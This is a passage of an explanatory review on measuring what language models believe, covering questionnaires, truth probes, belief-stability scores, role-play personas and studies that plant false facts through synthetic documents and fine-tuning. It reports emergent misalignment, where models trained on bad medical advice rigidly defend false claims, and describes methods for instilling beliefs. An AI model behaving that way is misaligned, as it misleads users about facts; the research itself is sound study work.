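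The advantage in persuasion is harder to interpret because the judge also tended to favour one side of a question. Across 24 judgments of the same question with different debaters, it chose the same side 84.5% of the time on average. Suppose a judge always picks the side it already favours, and the debater shares its view on 80% of questions. The debater then wins 80% of debates when arguing for its own belief and 20% when arguing against it, even if it argues equally well for both. A separate judge, GPT-5, compared individual arguments and tended to rate those against a model's belief as clearer and more relevant. To remove the effect of the judge's leaning, one would have to compare debaters who believe a side with debaters who don't, when both argue for that side of the same question.

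Stronger evidence that models act on stable priorities comes from Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*. They had models choose between two drugs, public policies or pieces of software, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. From one set of choices they estimated how much weight each attribute carried:

logit Pr(choose A) = β₀ + Σ β_f d_f,

where d_f is how many levels better option A is on attribute f, and β_f is the weight of that attribute. Suppose effectiveness has a weight of 1.2, ease of implementation has a weight of 0.8, and β₀ is 0. If policy A is one level more effective but two levels harder to implement, the logit is 1.2 − 1.6 = −0.4, and the model should choose A 40% of the time.

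The fitted weights predicted 80.4% of choices on new problems. But when the models named the attribute that had mattered most, they named the one with the largest estimated influence only 61.0% of the time. By a rough calculation, picking at random among the attributes that favoured the chosen option would match nearly half the time. The fitted weights therefore matched the models' choices much better than their explanations, and a researcher could learn more about a model's priorities from fifty of its decisions than from asking the model about them.

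### When beliefs and behaviour shift together

A researcher can also change the prompt, rather than compare models, and see whether belief scores and behaviour change together. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did this with eight models. They used an 18-item inventory of beliefs about whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, and a 42-question survey on subjects such as morality and human nature. They also recorded how often the models responded safely to 300 harmful requests and, for some of the models, how often they refused 250 harmless ones.

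A prompt about mindfulness and care raised the models' belief that the world is safe and alive. It also sharply increased the share of safe responses, with few extra refusals of harmless requests. Six of the models then held open-ended conversations with copies of themselves. Afterwards, their scores were higher on all four beliefs, and every model with room to improve gave more safe responses, although the increase was slight in GPT-4.1 nano.

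It is tempting to conclude that a kinder view of the world made the models safer. But a prompt can change the belief score and the behaviour separately. Suppose the researcher adds a page about clean air to half her conversations on cars, and gets these results (invented numbers):

| Prompt | Score on the car statement | Councils advised to close |
|---|---|---|
| No added page | 3 | 50% |
| No added page | 4 | 50% |
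| Page about clean air | 4 | 70% |
| Page about clean air | 5 | 70% |

The score and the advice correlate at 0.71 over all four rows because the page raised both. Among conversations with the same prompt, the advice is no different when the score is higher.

Other results from the same study count against the simple causal explanation. Models told in the prompt that they were tax accountants who help clients evade taxes rated the world as slightly less good and less safe, but their safe responses rose sharply, largely because they refused more requests of every kind. In one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, even a conversation about arithmetic made harmful requests less likely to succeed.

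Comparing a base model with its assistant version also suggests that believing in a good and safe world is not the main cause of safe behaviour. The base model of Llama 3.1 70B scored within the human range on three of the four beliefs, and just below it on how enticing the world is. The instruction-tuned version rated the world as significantly less good, less safe and less alive, but responded safely more often. If these beliefs were the main cause of safe behaviour, we would expect the training to have made the model less safe. Lopez-Sola and colleagues suggest that training a model to anticipate harm may make its view of the world more negative. However, this is only one pair of models, and the labels and order of options affect base models' answers more, so the format may explain part of the difference.

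In an exploratory analysis, a shift towards moral relativism correlated most strongly with safer responses (0.66). The shift also correlated with refusing harmless requests (0.53), so it may partly reflect a general readiness to refuse. If the survey's 119 positions were independent and unrelated to safety, the strongest correlation with 20 data points would still typically be about 0.58 by chance.

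Lopez-Sola and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational, and say that establishing a cause would require changing the worldview while holding the persona fixed. Changing the same belief in several unrelated ways would also help. If safety changed with the belief each time, regardless of the prompt, the causal claim would be much more convincing.

### When the task is the poor measure

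A defender of questionnaires can answer all the disappointing correlations by blaming the tasks. Noise in a task weakens a correlation just as noise in a score does:

expected correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the task).

A model's view of cars might correlate at 0.6 with its general tendency to recommend closure. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7 and a single piece of advice has a reliability of 0.3, the researcher should expect to see a correlation of only 0.27. Averaging over five pieces of advice would raise that second reliability to 0.68 and the expected correlation to 0.41.

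Random noise does not seem to explain the results of Jung and colleagues. Based on their published averages and standard deviations, the five-run averages have a reliability of about 0.83 for the reference letters and 0.99 for the housing recommendations. Noise also pulls correlations towards zero, so we would not expect it to make them negative.

But a repeatable task can still measure the wrong thing. The sexism score counts "communal" words such as "warm" and "caring", which people use more often in letters about women. The published word list also includes "him" and "her", but not "his". A 400-word letter for Joseph with four uses of "him", eight of "his" and ten other communal words contains 14 words from the list. The same letter for Kelly, with only the name and pronouns changed, contains 22, because "her" replaces both "him" and "his". The odds of a communal word are then 1.6 times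 as high in Kelly's letter. This category is one of five in the overall score, so pronouns alone would raise the score from 1.00 to 1.12. The models' actual scores ranged only from 1.42 to 1.75, and some of the differences between them may come from how often they use pronouns.

The housing task may partly measure what a model knows. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the gap between recommendations to white and Black users grew steadily with size, from 0.86 in the smallest to 3.21 in the largest. The tiny Gemma 3 1B had almost no gap. A model that can't tell rich neighbourhoods from poor ones can't steer users towards either, even if its training data was prejudiced. If larger models are also better at recognising the acceptable answer on a racism questionnaire, size alone could produce the negative correlation.

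Some of the dilemmas may also be poor measures of the values they are meant to test. One is about whether to confront a family friend who refuses to wash, and confronting her counts as support for moral purity. A model could recommend this for purely practical reasons.

The answers a model is allowed to give can affect how consistent it looks as much as the choice of task does. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, had 24 models compare 16 values in the abstract, such as truthfulness against privacy, and then choose between actions in dilemmas where the values conflict. When Llama 3.1 405B had to pick a side in both parts, its two rankings of the values correlated at about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract part, and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking, the correlation rose to about 0.7. Forced choices had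 apparently added preferences that the model did not really have. But when models could stay neutral in the dilemmas as well, many did so most of the time, and the correlations fell to around zero or below.

Blaming the task is a reasonable reply, but the defender should have to support it with evidence. The researcher can test it by giving the models several tasks on the same subject, such as advising councils, planning a visitor's day in town and dividing a transport budget. She has to vary the position of the options, since Meyer and colleagues found that response bias affects choices in tasks as well as answers to questionnaires. If models that favour closure in one task also favour it in the others, but the car statement predicts none of these choices, the fault lies with the questionnaire. If choices in one task don't predict choices in the others either, the models may have no general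 view on cars for a questionnaire to find, or each task may be measuring something else.

The reply also matters less to someone with a particular use in mind. The neighbourhoods a model recommends affect a house-hunter in the same way whether the gap comes from prejudice or from knowledge of the housing market. In either case, a low score on a racism questionnaire would have given false reassurance. Jung and colleagues therefore recommend tests that stay close to real use, with psychological theory as a guide to what the tests should cover.

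## Checking scores against the model's internal states

If the 4 on the car statement comes from a stored state, researchers should be able to look for that state without relying on the model's written answers. They can do this with open-weight models, whose developers publish the network. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property of a text, such as whether it is true, from the numbers the model computes while processing it.

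### How a truth probe works

A model processes text in a series of steps called layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. To train a truth probe, researchers give the model statements they know to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy". They record the activations at one layer, usually for the last token of each statement, and fit weights that separate the true statements from the false ones. A common type of probe computes

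Pr(true) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b))),

where each h is an activation, each w is its weight and b is a constant. Real models have thousands of activations per token. If there were only two, with values 2 and 1, weights 0.8 and −0.5, and b = −0.1, the sum would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.0 and the probe would output 0.73. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, often called a truth direction, and moving the activations along it raises the score.

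If the probe also works on statements outside its training set, the activations contain information that correlates with truth. The model may still not use that information. For example, when a model translates "Paris is in Italy" into German, a probe may correctly classify the statement as false, but the statement's falsity doesn't affect the translation.

To test whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers have to change the activations and see how its answers change. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes an experiment in which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true while shifting its activations along a candidate truth direction. If such shifts systematically make the model's answers worse, the model was probably using the information along that direction to answer.

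The 0.73 is the probe's estimate of the probability that a statement belongs with the true ones in its training set, which is not necessarily the model's credence. A probe trained on other statements, or at another layer, could give a different number.

### Four standards for calling a state a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

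*Accuracy* means that the state is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to have true beliefs. But many other properties coincide with truth on these questions. Researchers need statements with known answers, so the true ones also tend to be easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe could learn to detect either of these properties instead of truth.

In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a type of truth probe that was over 80% accurate on common facts. When they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing. This happened even when they trained the probe on other negated sentences.

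*Coherence* means the scores fit together. A statement and its negation should get opposite scores, and "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same score as "The dog is to the left of the cup". The method should also work on combined statements, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, for example, but the two possibilities should still get opposite scores. But a state that tracked what most Westerners believe could also be fairly coherent, so coherence alone can't identify a belief.

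*Uniformity* means that the same method of reading the model's internal state works across subjects. Without it, a probe trained on statements about cities can't be relied on to show what the model believes about air pollution. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that truth directions depend heavily on the layer and emerge in earlier layers for factual tasks than for reasoning tasks. Even a simple instruction to judge whether a statement is correct changed the directions and how well the probes generalised. A probe trained on bare statements might therefore fail when the same statements appear in a council's request for advice.

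*Use* means that the state helps determine the output in the way a belief would. Suppose someone going out in the rain asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false and the model then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. A general test is harder to design because what a model does with a belief depends on its other aims. An honest model and a deceptive one would both benefit from true beliefs but would write different things.

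### How well a belief survives beside others

These standards apply to a model's beliefs at one moment. In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) ask how stable a belief remains when the model considers it together with other claims it accepts or leaves open. A model might give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile than its belief about Paris, although both have the same score.

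Their probe gives each statement a probability of being true, false or neither. If "true" is the most probable, they count the statement as a belief, and if "false" is the most probable, they count it as rejected. The belief threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among all the model's beliefs in that subject. To see how a belief P fares beside another statement x, they give the model the sentence "Given x, P" and apply a second probe, trained on sentences of this form. Graded belief stability is then

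γ(P) = (number of other statements x, not rejected, for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of other statements not rejected).

Suppose P is the claim that closing a city centre to cars cuts air pollution there, and there are ten other statements about traffic that the model does not reject. P stays above the threshold when paired with eight of them, including "Many drivers switch to buses". It falls below when paired with either of the other two, one of which is "Drivers take longer routes around the centre". P's stability is therefore 8/10 = 0.8.

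The score depends on which other statements the researchers include. If they added 90 statements about unrelated subjects, and P stayed above the threshold alongside all of them, its stability would rise to 98/100 without any change in the model. One weak belief can also lower the threshold for all the others. If the weakest belief has a probability of 0.36, a claim that falls from 0.95 to 0.40 still counts as surviving, even if the probe now assigns 0.50 to "false".

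Dies and colleagues measured stability in 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The median of the models' average scores was 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for what medicines treat. A belief's own probability explained less than half of the variation in stability. The same statements also tended to be unusually stable or fragile across models, although the researchers note that every model was tested on the same statements with the same kind of probe.

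Part of the difference between subjects may come from errors in the second probe. The researchers labelled its training sentences so that "Given x, P" counts as true whenever P is true and x is not false. A perfect probe would therefore give nearly every true belief a stability close to 1. A lower average for medicines could mean that those beliefs are fragile, or only that the probe makes more mistakes on medical sentences.

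A behavioural test gives some reason to think that the score captures more than such errors. The researchers paired beliefs that had similar probabilities but different stability. They asked the model whether each statement was true, then challenged its answer three times. If u₀ is the probability of its first answer and u₁, u₂ and u₃ are the probabilities of that same answer after each challenge, the movement is

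M = (|u₁ − u₀| + |u₂ − u₁| + |u₃ − u₂|) / 3.

For probabilities of 0.95, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.85, M = (0.15 + 0.10 + 0.05) / 3 = 0.10.

The less stable beliefs moved more, on average, in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. The differences were small, with medians between 0.011 and 0.026. The 95% interval was entirely above zero in 11 combinations and entirely below zero in one. It included zero in the other 24. These results are decent evidence that less stable beliefs tend to move more, but they are too weak to predict how a particular belief will respond to a challenge.

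The exact values also depend on how the conditional probabilities are estimated. When the researchers used another method, the scores bunched up near 1, although the rankings agreed to some extent. A stability of 0.88 is therefore not comparable with a figure from another study. A high value also does not mean that a belief is reliable, since a false belief that resisted all evidence would be stable too.

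### Familiar fiction and invented facts

An earlier study looked at which kinds of statement unsettle a model's true beliefs. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, compared statements from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", with statements about things that don't exist even in fiction, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". They put 100 statements of one kind in a prompt, then asked 21 models whether a true statement was true, false or neither. The table gives the median share of true beliefs that the models gave up:

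| Statements in the prompt | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with names that resemble real ones | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with names that resemble fictional ones | 53% | 67% |
| From fiction | 27% | 34% |
| From fiction, and correct within the story | 17% | 29% |

Unfamiliar statements were more disruptive than familiar fiction, though the difference was less clear for medical claims. But the study counted "neither", like "false", as giving up a belief. After a hundred statements about nonexistent places, a model may be more likely to answer "neither" even if its belief about where Surat is hasn't weakened.

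The researchers repeated the comparison with probes, and far fewer beliefs changed: under 2% for cities, 4% for medicine and 8% for definitions. For this test, they relabelled the fictional or invented statements as true and retrained the probe, rather than changing the prompt, so the model's activations stayed the same. The low figures therefore show that the probe's boundary hardly moved, not that the models privately kept beliefs they had given up in writing. Testing whether the prompt changed the model's internal state would require applying an unchanged probe to the activations the model produces after reading the prompt.

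Graded stability scores each belief separately, while the familiarity study gives a rate for a whole set of beliefs. Both suggest that a model can affirm two beliefs equally readily even when other statements disturb one more easily than the other.

### Whether a model believes what its character says

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used probes to test whether a model that plays a character comes to represent the character's views as true. They used 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. For each one, they wrote false statements that the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", and false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected.

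The researchers created the personas using prompts, example answers and two kinds of further training. Ordinary fine-tuning used 300 in-character answers. A more intensive method, Open Character Training, also trained the model to prefer replies that fit a written account of the character's worldview, and to reflect on itself as that character. For comparison, the researchers included models trained on bad medical advice. These models showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave on unrelated subjects.

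To test commitment, they wrote a false claim into the model's previous reply and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." A judge model decided whether the model defended the claim. They also asked follow-up questions whose answers depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B, with the rise in probe score on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones:

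| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

(The +0.12 appears elsewhere in the paper as a gap relative to the matched false statements, so it may not be strictly comparable with the other two. The +0.28 covers two kinds of false historical claim, while the other figures in that row cover 13 kinds of claim.)

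After ordinary fine-tuning, the model identified itself as the persona 98.4% of the time, but the probe still placed most of the persona's false beliefs closer to false statements than to true ones. The model also usually withdrew those claims when challenged, often while staying in character. A questionnaire given to the "Darwin" persona would therefore have recorded views that the model mostly neither represented as true nor defended.

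Within these fine-tuned models, probe scores only weakly predicted which claims the model would defend, with an average correlation of 0.21. The model defended about 7% of claims with a probe score one standard deviation below the mean, and 27% of those one standard deviation above it. The probe may be part of the reason the correlation was weak. This analysis used layer 30, and when the researchers checked that layer on Llama, a probe trained on plain text failed to separate true statements from false ones in chat format. They chose a later layer for their main results, and the correlation there might be different.

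The misaligned models showed no such relationship. They defended false claims at high rates in every category, including plain factual errors such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany", for which Llama's probe score had risen by only 0.01. Llama also defended true statements less often (35% of the time) than false ones (56%), so the fact that it defended a claim did not indicate that it represented the claim as true. Sturgeon and colleagues call this pattern general rigidity.

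Defending a claim is not evidence of belief if the model defends all claims equally often. If a hypothetical model defends 60% of the claims it represents as true and 10% of the others, a defence multiplies the odds that it represents the claim as true by six. If it defends 60% of both, a defence doesn't change the odds. Researchers who use resistance to argument as a sign of belief therefore need control claims that the model has no reason to believe. The fine-tuned personas passed this check, since they defended 64.9% of true statements that the person would have accepted and only 0.5% of false ones that the person would have rejected.

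### Planting a belief to test the measures

Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary model believes, so when a probe and a questionnaire disagree, researchers can't tell from the disagreement alone which is wrong. They can address this by training a model towards a belief they choose and checking which measures detect it.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, planted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. Some were plausible recent events, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. One method was a persuasive prompt. Another was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the fact as true, mixed with ordinary web text. (A third, editing the network directly, worked poorly.) They then tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it kept the fact under pressure,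 and whether probes classified it as true:

| Test | Fact given in a prompt | Plausible fact, planted with documents | Absurd fact, planted with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related tasks, such as writing code for an oven | Uses the fact, unless it is absurd | Uses the fact | Uses it less consistently |
| Challenge from another model | Often gives it up | Usually keeps it | Holds it less firmly |
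| Standard truth probe | Reads as true, unless it is absurd | Reads as true | Often fails to read as true |
| Probe trained to spot planted falsehoods | Usually spots it | Misses the most plausible ones | Usually spots it |

A standard truth probe alone would not have distinguished a fact given in a prompt from one learned from documents, although models often abandoned the prompted fact when challenged. The tests could also give conflicting results for the same model. A model with the planted law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. There may be no single answer to whether that model believes the law.

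For the stricter probe, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and used another 20 that they had not planted. Each time, they trained the probe on 59 facts and tested it on the one left out. It missed all the false events dated after the model's training data ended and three of the five dated before then.

Even where the probe succeeds, the model may still believe the planted fact. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe seemed to rely partly on how normal a statement was. The probe may therefore have detected traces of those documents rather than disbelief.

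The role-play study found that prompts hardly changed truth representations, but in Slocum and colleagues' study, false facts given in prompts passed a standard truth probe. The content of the prompts may explain the difference. Slocum and colleagues had a model write 20 prompts arguing that the false fact was true and used the most convincing one. The role-play prompts asked the model to speak as someone from another era, such as Darwin, which doesn't give it a reason to think that the aether exists.

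Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, planted beliefs about the self. They trained ten models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, written from one of six beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of each. They then gave the models 96 new situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. The model's choice was the reply r with the highest

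score(r) = (1/n) · Σ ln P(token),

where n is the number of tokens in r. Dividing by n makes the correction for length that the formula of Song and colleagues lacked.

Before training, the models chose the reply for any given belief 16.7% of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. After training, they chose the reply for the planted belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often on kinds of question that the training had not covered. Training on neutral reactions did not have the same effect, but it led three models to choose "worthy" 14 to 24 points more often. Without this neutral training as a control, the researchers could have mistaken a side effect of training for a planted belief.

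Standard rating scales for self-esteem, loneliness and confidence in one's abilities detected less. Scores became more positive or negative as expected, but did not reliably show which belief the researchers had planted. Some behaviour was more specific to the planted belief. Models trained to see themselves as incapable were about three to six times as likely to choose "I don't know" as models trained to see themselves as capable, on questions that both could answer correctly. Training models to see themselves as unlovable had no clear effect on their behaviour.

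The researchers also estimated a direction in the activations from 12 of the situations and added it to a model that had not received the training. With the best settings, this produced 30% to 60% of the shift from training, which is evidence that the direction influences the model's choices.

Wu and colleagues measured how strongly one Llama model favoured each reply after the neutral prompt "Say something". When they subtracted this preference, the shift fell to 6.1 points and was no longer specific to the planted belief. Much of what the questionnaire measured in that model was therefore a preference for certain replies regardless of the situation. The researchers did not test how the models responded to contrary evidence, so the study can't show whether the planted beliefs were rigid.

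### From facts to opinions

Most of this evidence concerns facts, because truth probes need statements with agreed answers. The car statement has no agreed answer. A truth probe will still produce a number for it, but that number could reflect how often the statement appears in print, how widely people accept it or how reasonable it sounds.

The role-play study did apply truth probes to some moral statements. For example, it labelled "Helping a stranger in distress is a foolish risk that invites exploitation" as false. Few people would object to that label, but it is still the researchers' moral judgement, and labelling the car statement true or false would mean taking a side.

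Researchers could instead train a probe on statements the model endorses and rejects, but if the labels came from a questionnaire, the probe would also learn the questionnaire's biases. A probe for endorsement can also detect who would hold a view rather than whether the model holds it. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to separate false claims that a persona would have accepted from false claims it would have rejected. It was 95.2% accurate, and its direction was almost unrelated to the truth direction, which suggests that the activations contain information about who would hold a view, separately from whether it is true. A probe for support of car-free centres might therefore only recognise what an environmentalist would typically say.

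Coherence is easier to test, using the same negations and paraphrases that test questionnaire answers. Graded stability would need more care, because the formula would count a conditional opinion as fragile. For example, someone who supports closure only where buses are frequent should stop supporting it when told "The buses stop at six".

Training an opinion into a model would give researchers a known answer to check scores against, which the subject itself can't supply. They could train one copy of a model on the reactions of people who favour closure, another on those of opponents and a third on neutral remarks about traffic. None of the training texts should contain the questionnaire's statements. A fourth copy, trained to support free buses, would have a similar environmental tone but no trained view on closure. A valid measure of stance on closure should give the first two copies clearly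 different scores and should not score the fourth as a supporter. To test a rigidity score, researchers could keep the initial views in the training texts the same but vary whether people change their minds when given good reasons.

They would then look for a direction that separates supporters from opponents, shift an untrained model along it and ask it to advise a council. If the advice moved towards closure while the model's answers about other policies stayed the same, that would be evidence that the direction influences that particular opinion. Slocum and colleagues say they have not yet tested values and other non-factual beliefs.

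A measure that works on planted opinions may still fail on ordinary ones. Training can leave traces unrelated to the opinion, as training on the invented documents seems to have done, and a probe that relied on those traces would miss an opinion the model had learned from ordinary text. Researchers would also have to check whether the probe predicts which policies an unmodified model recommends.
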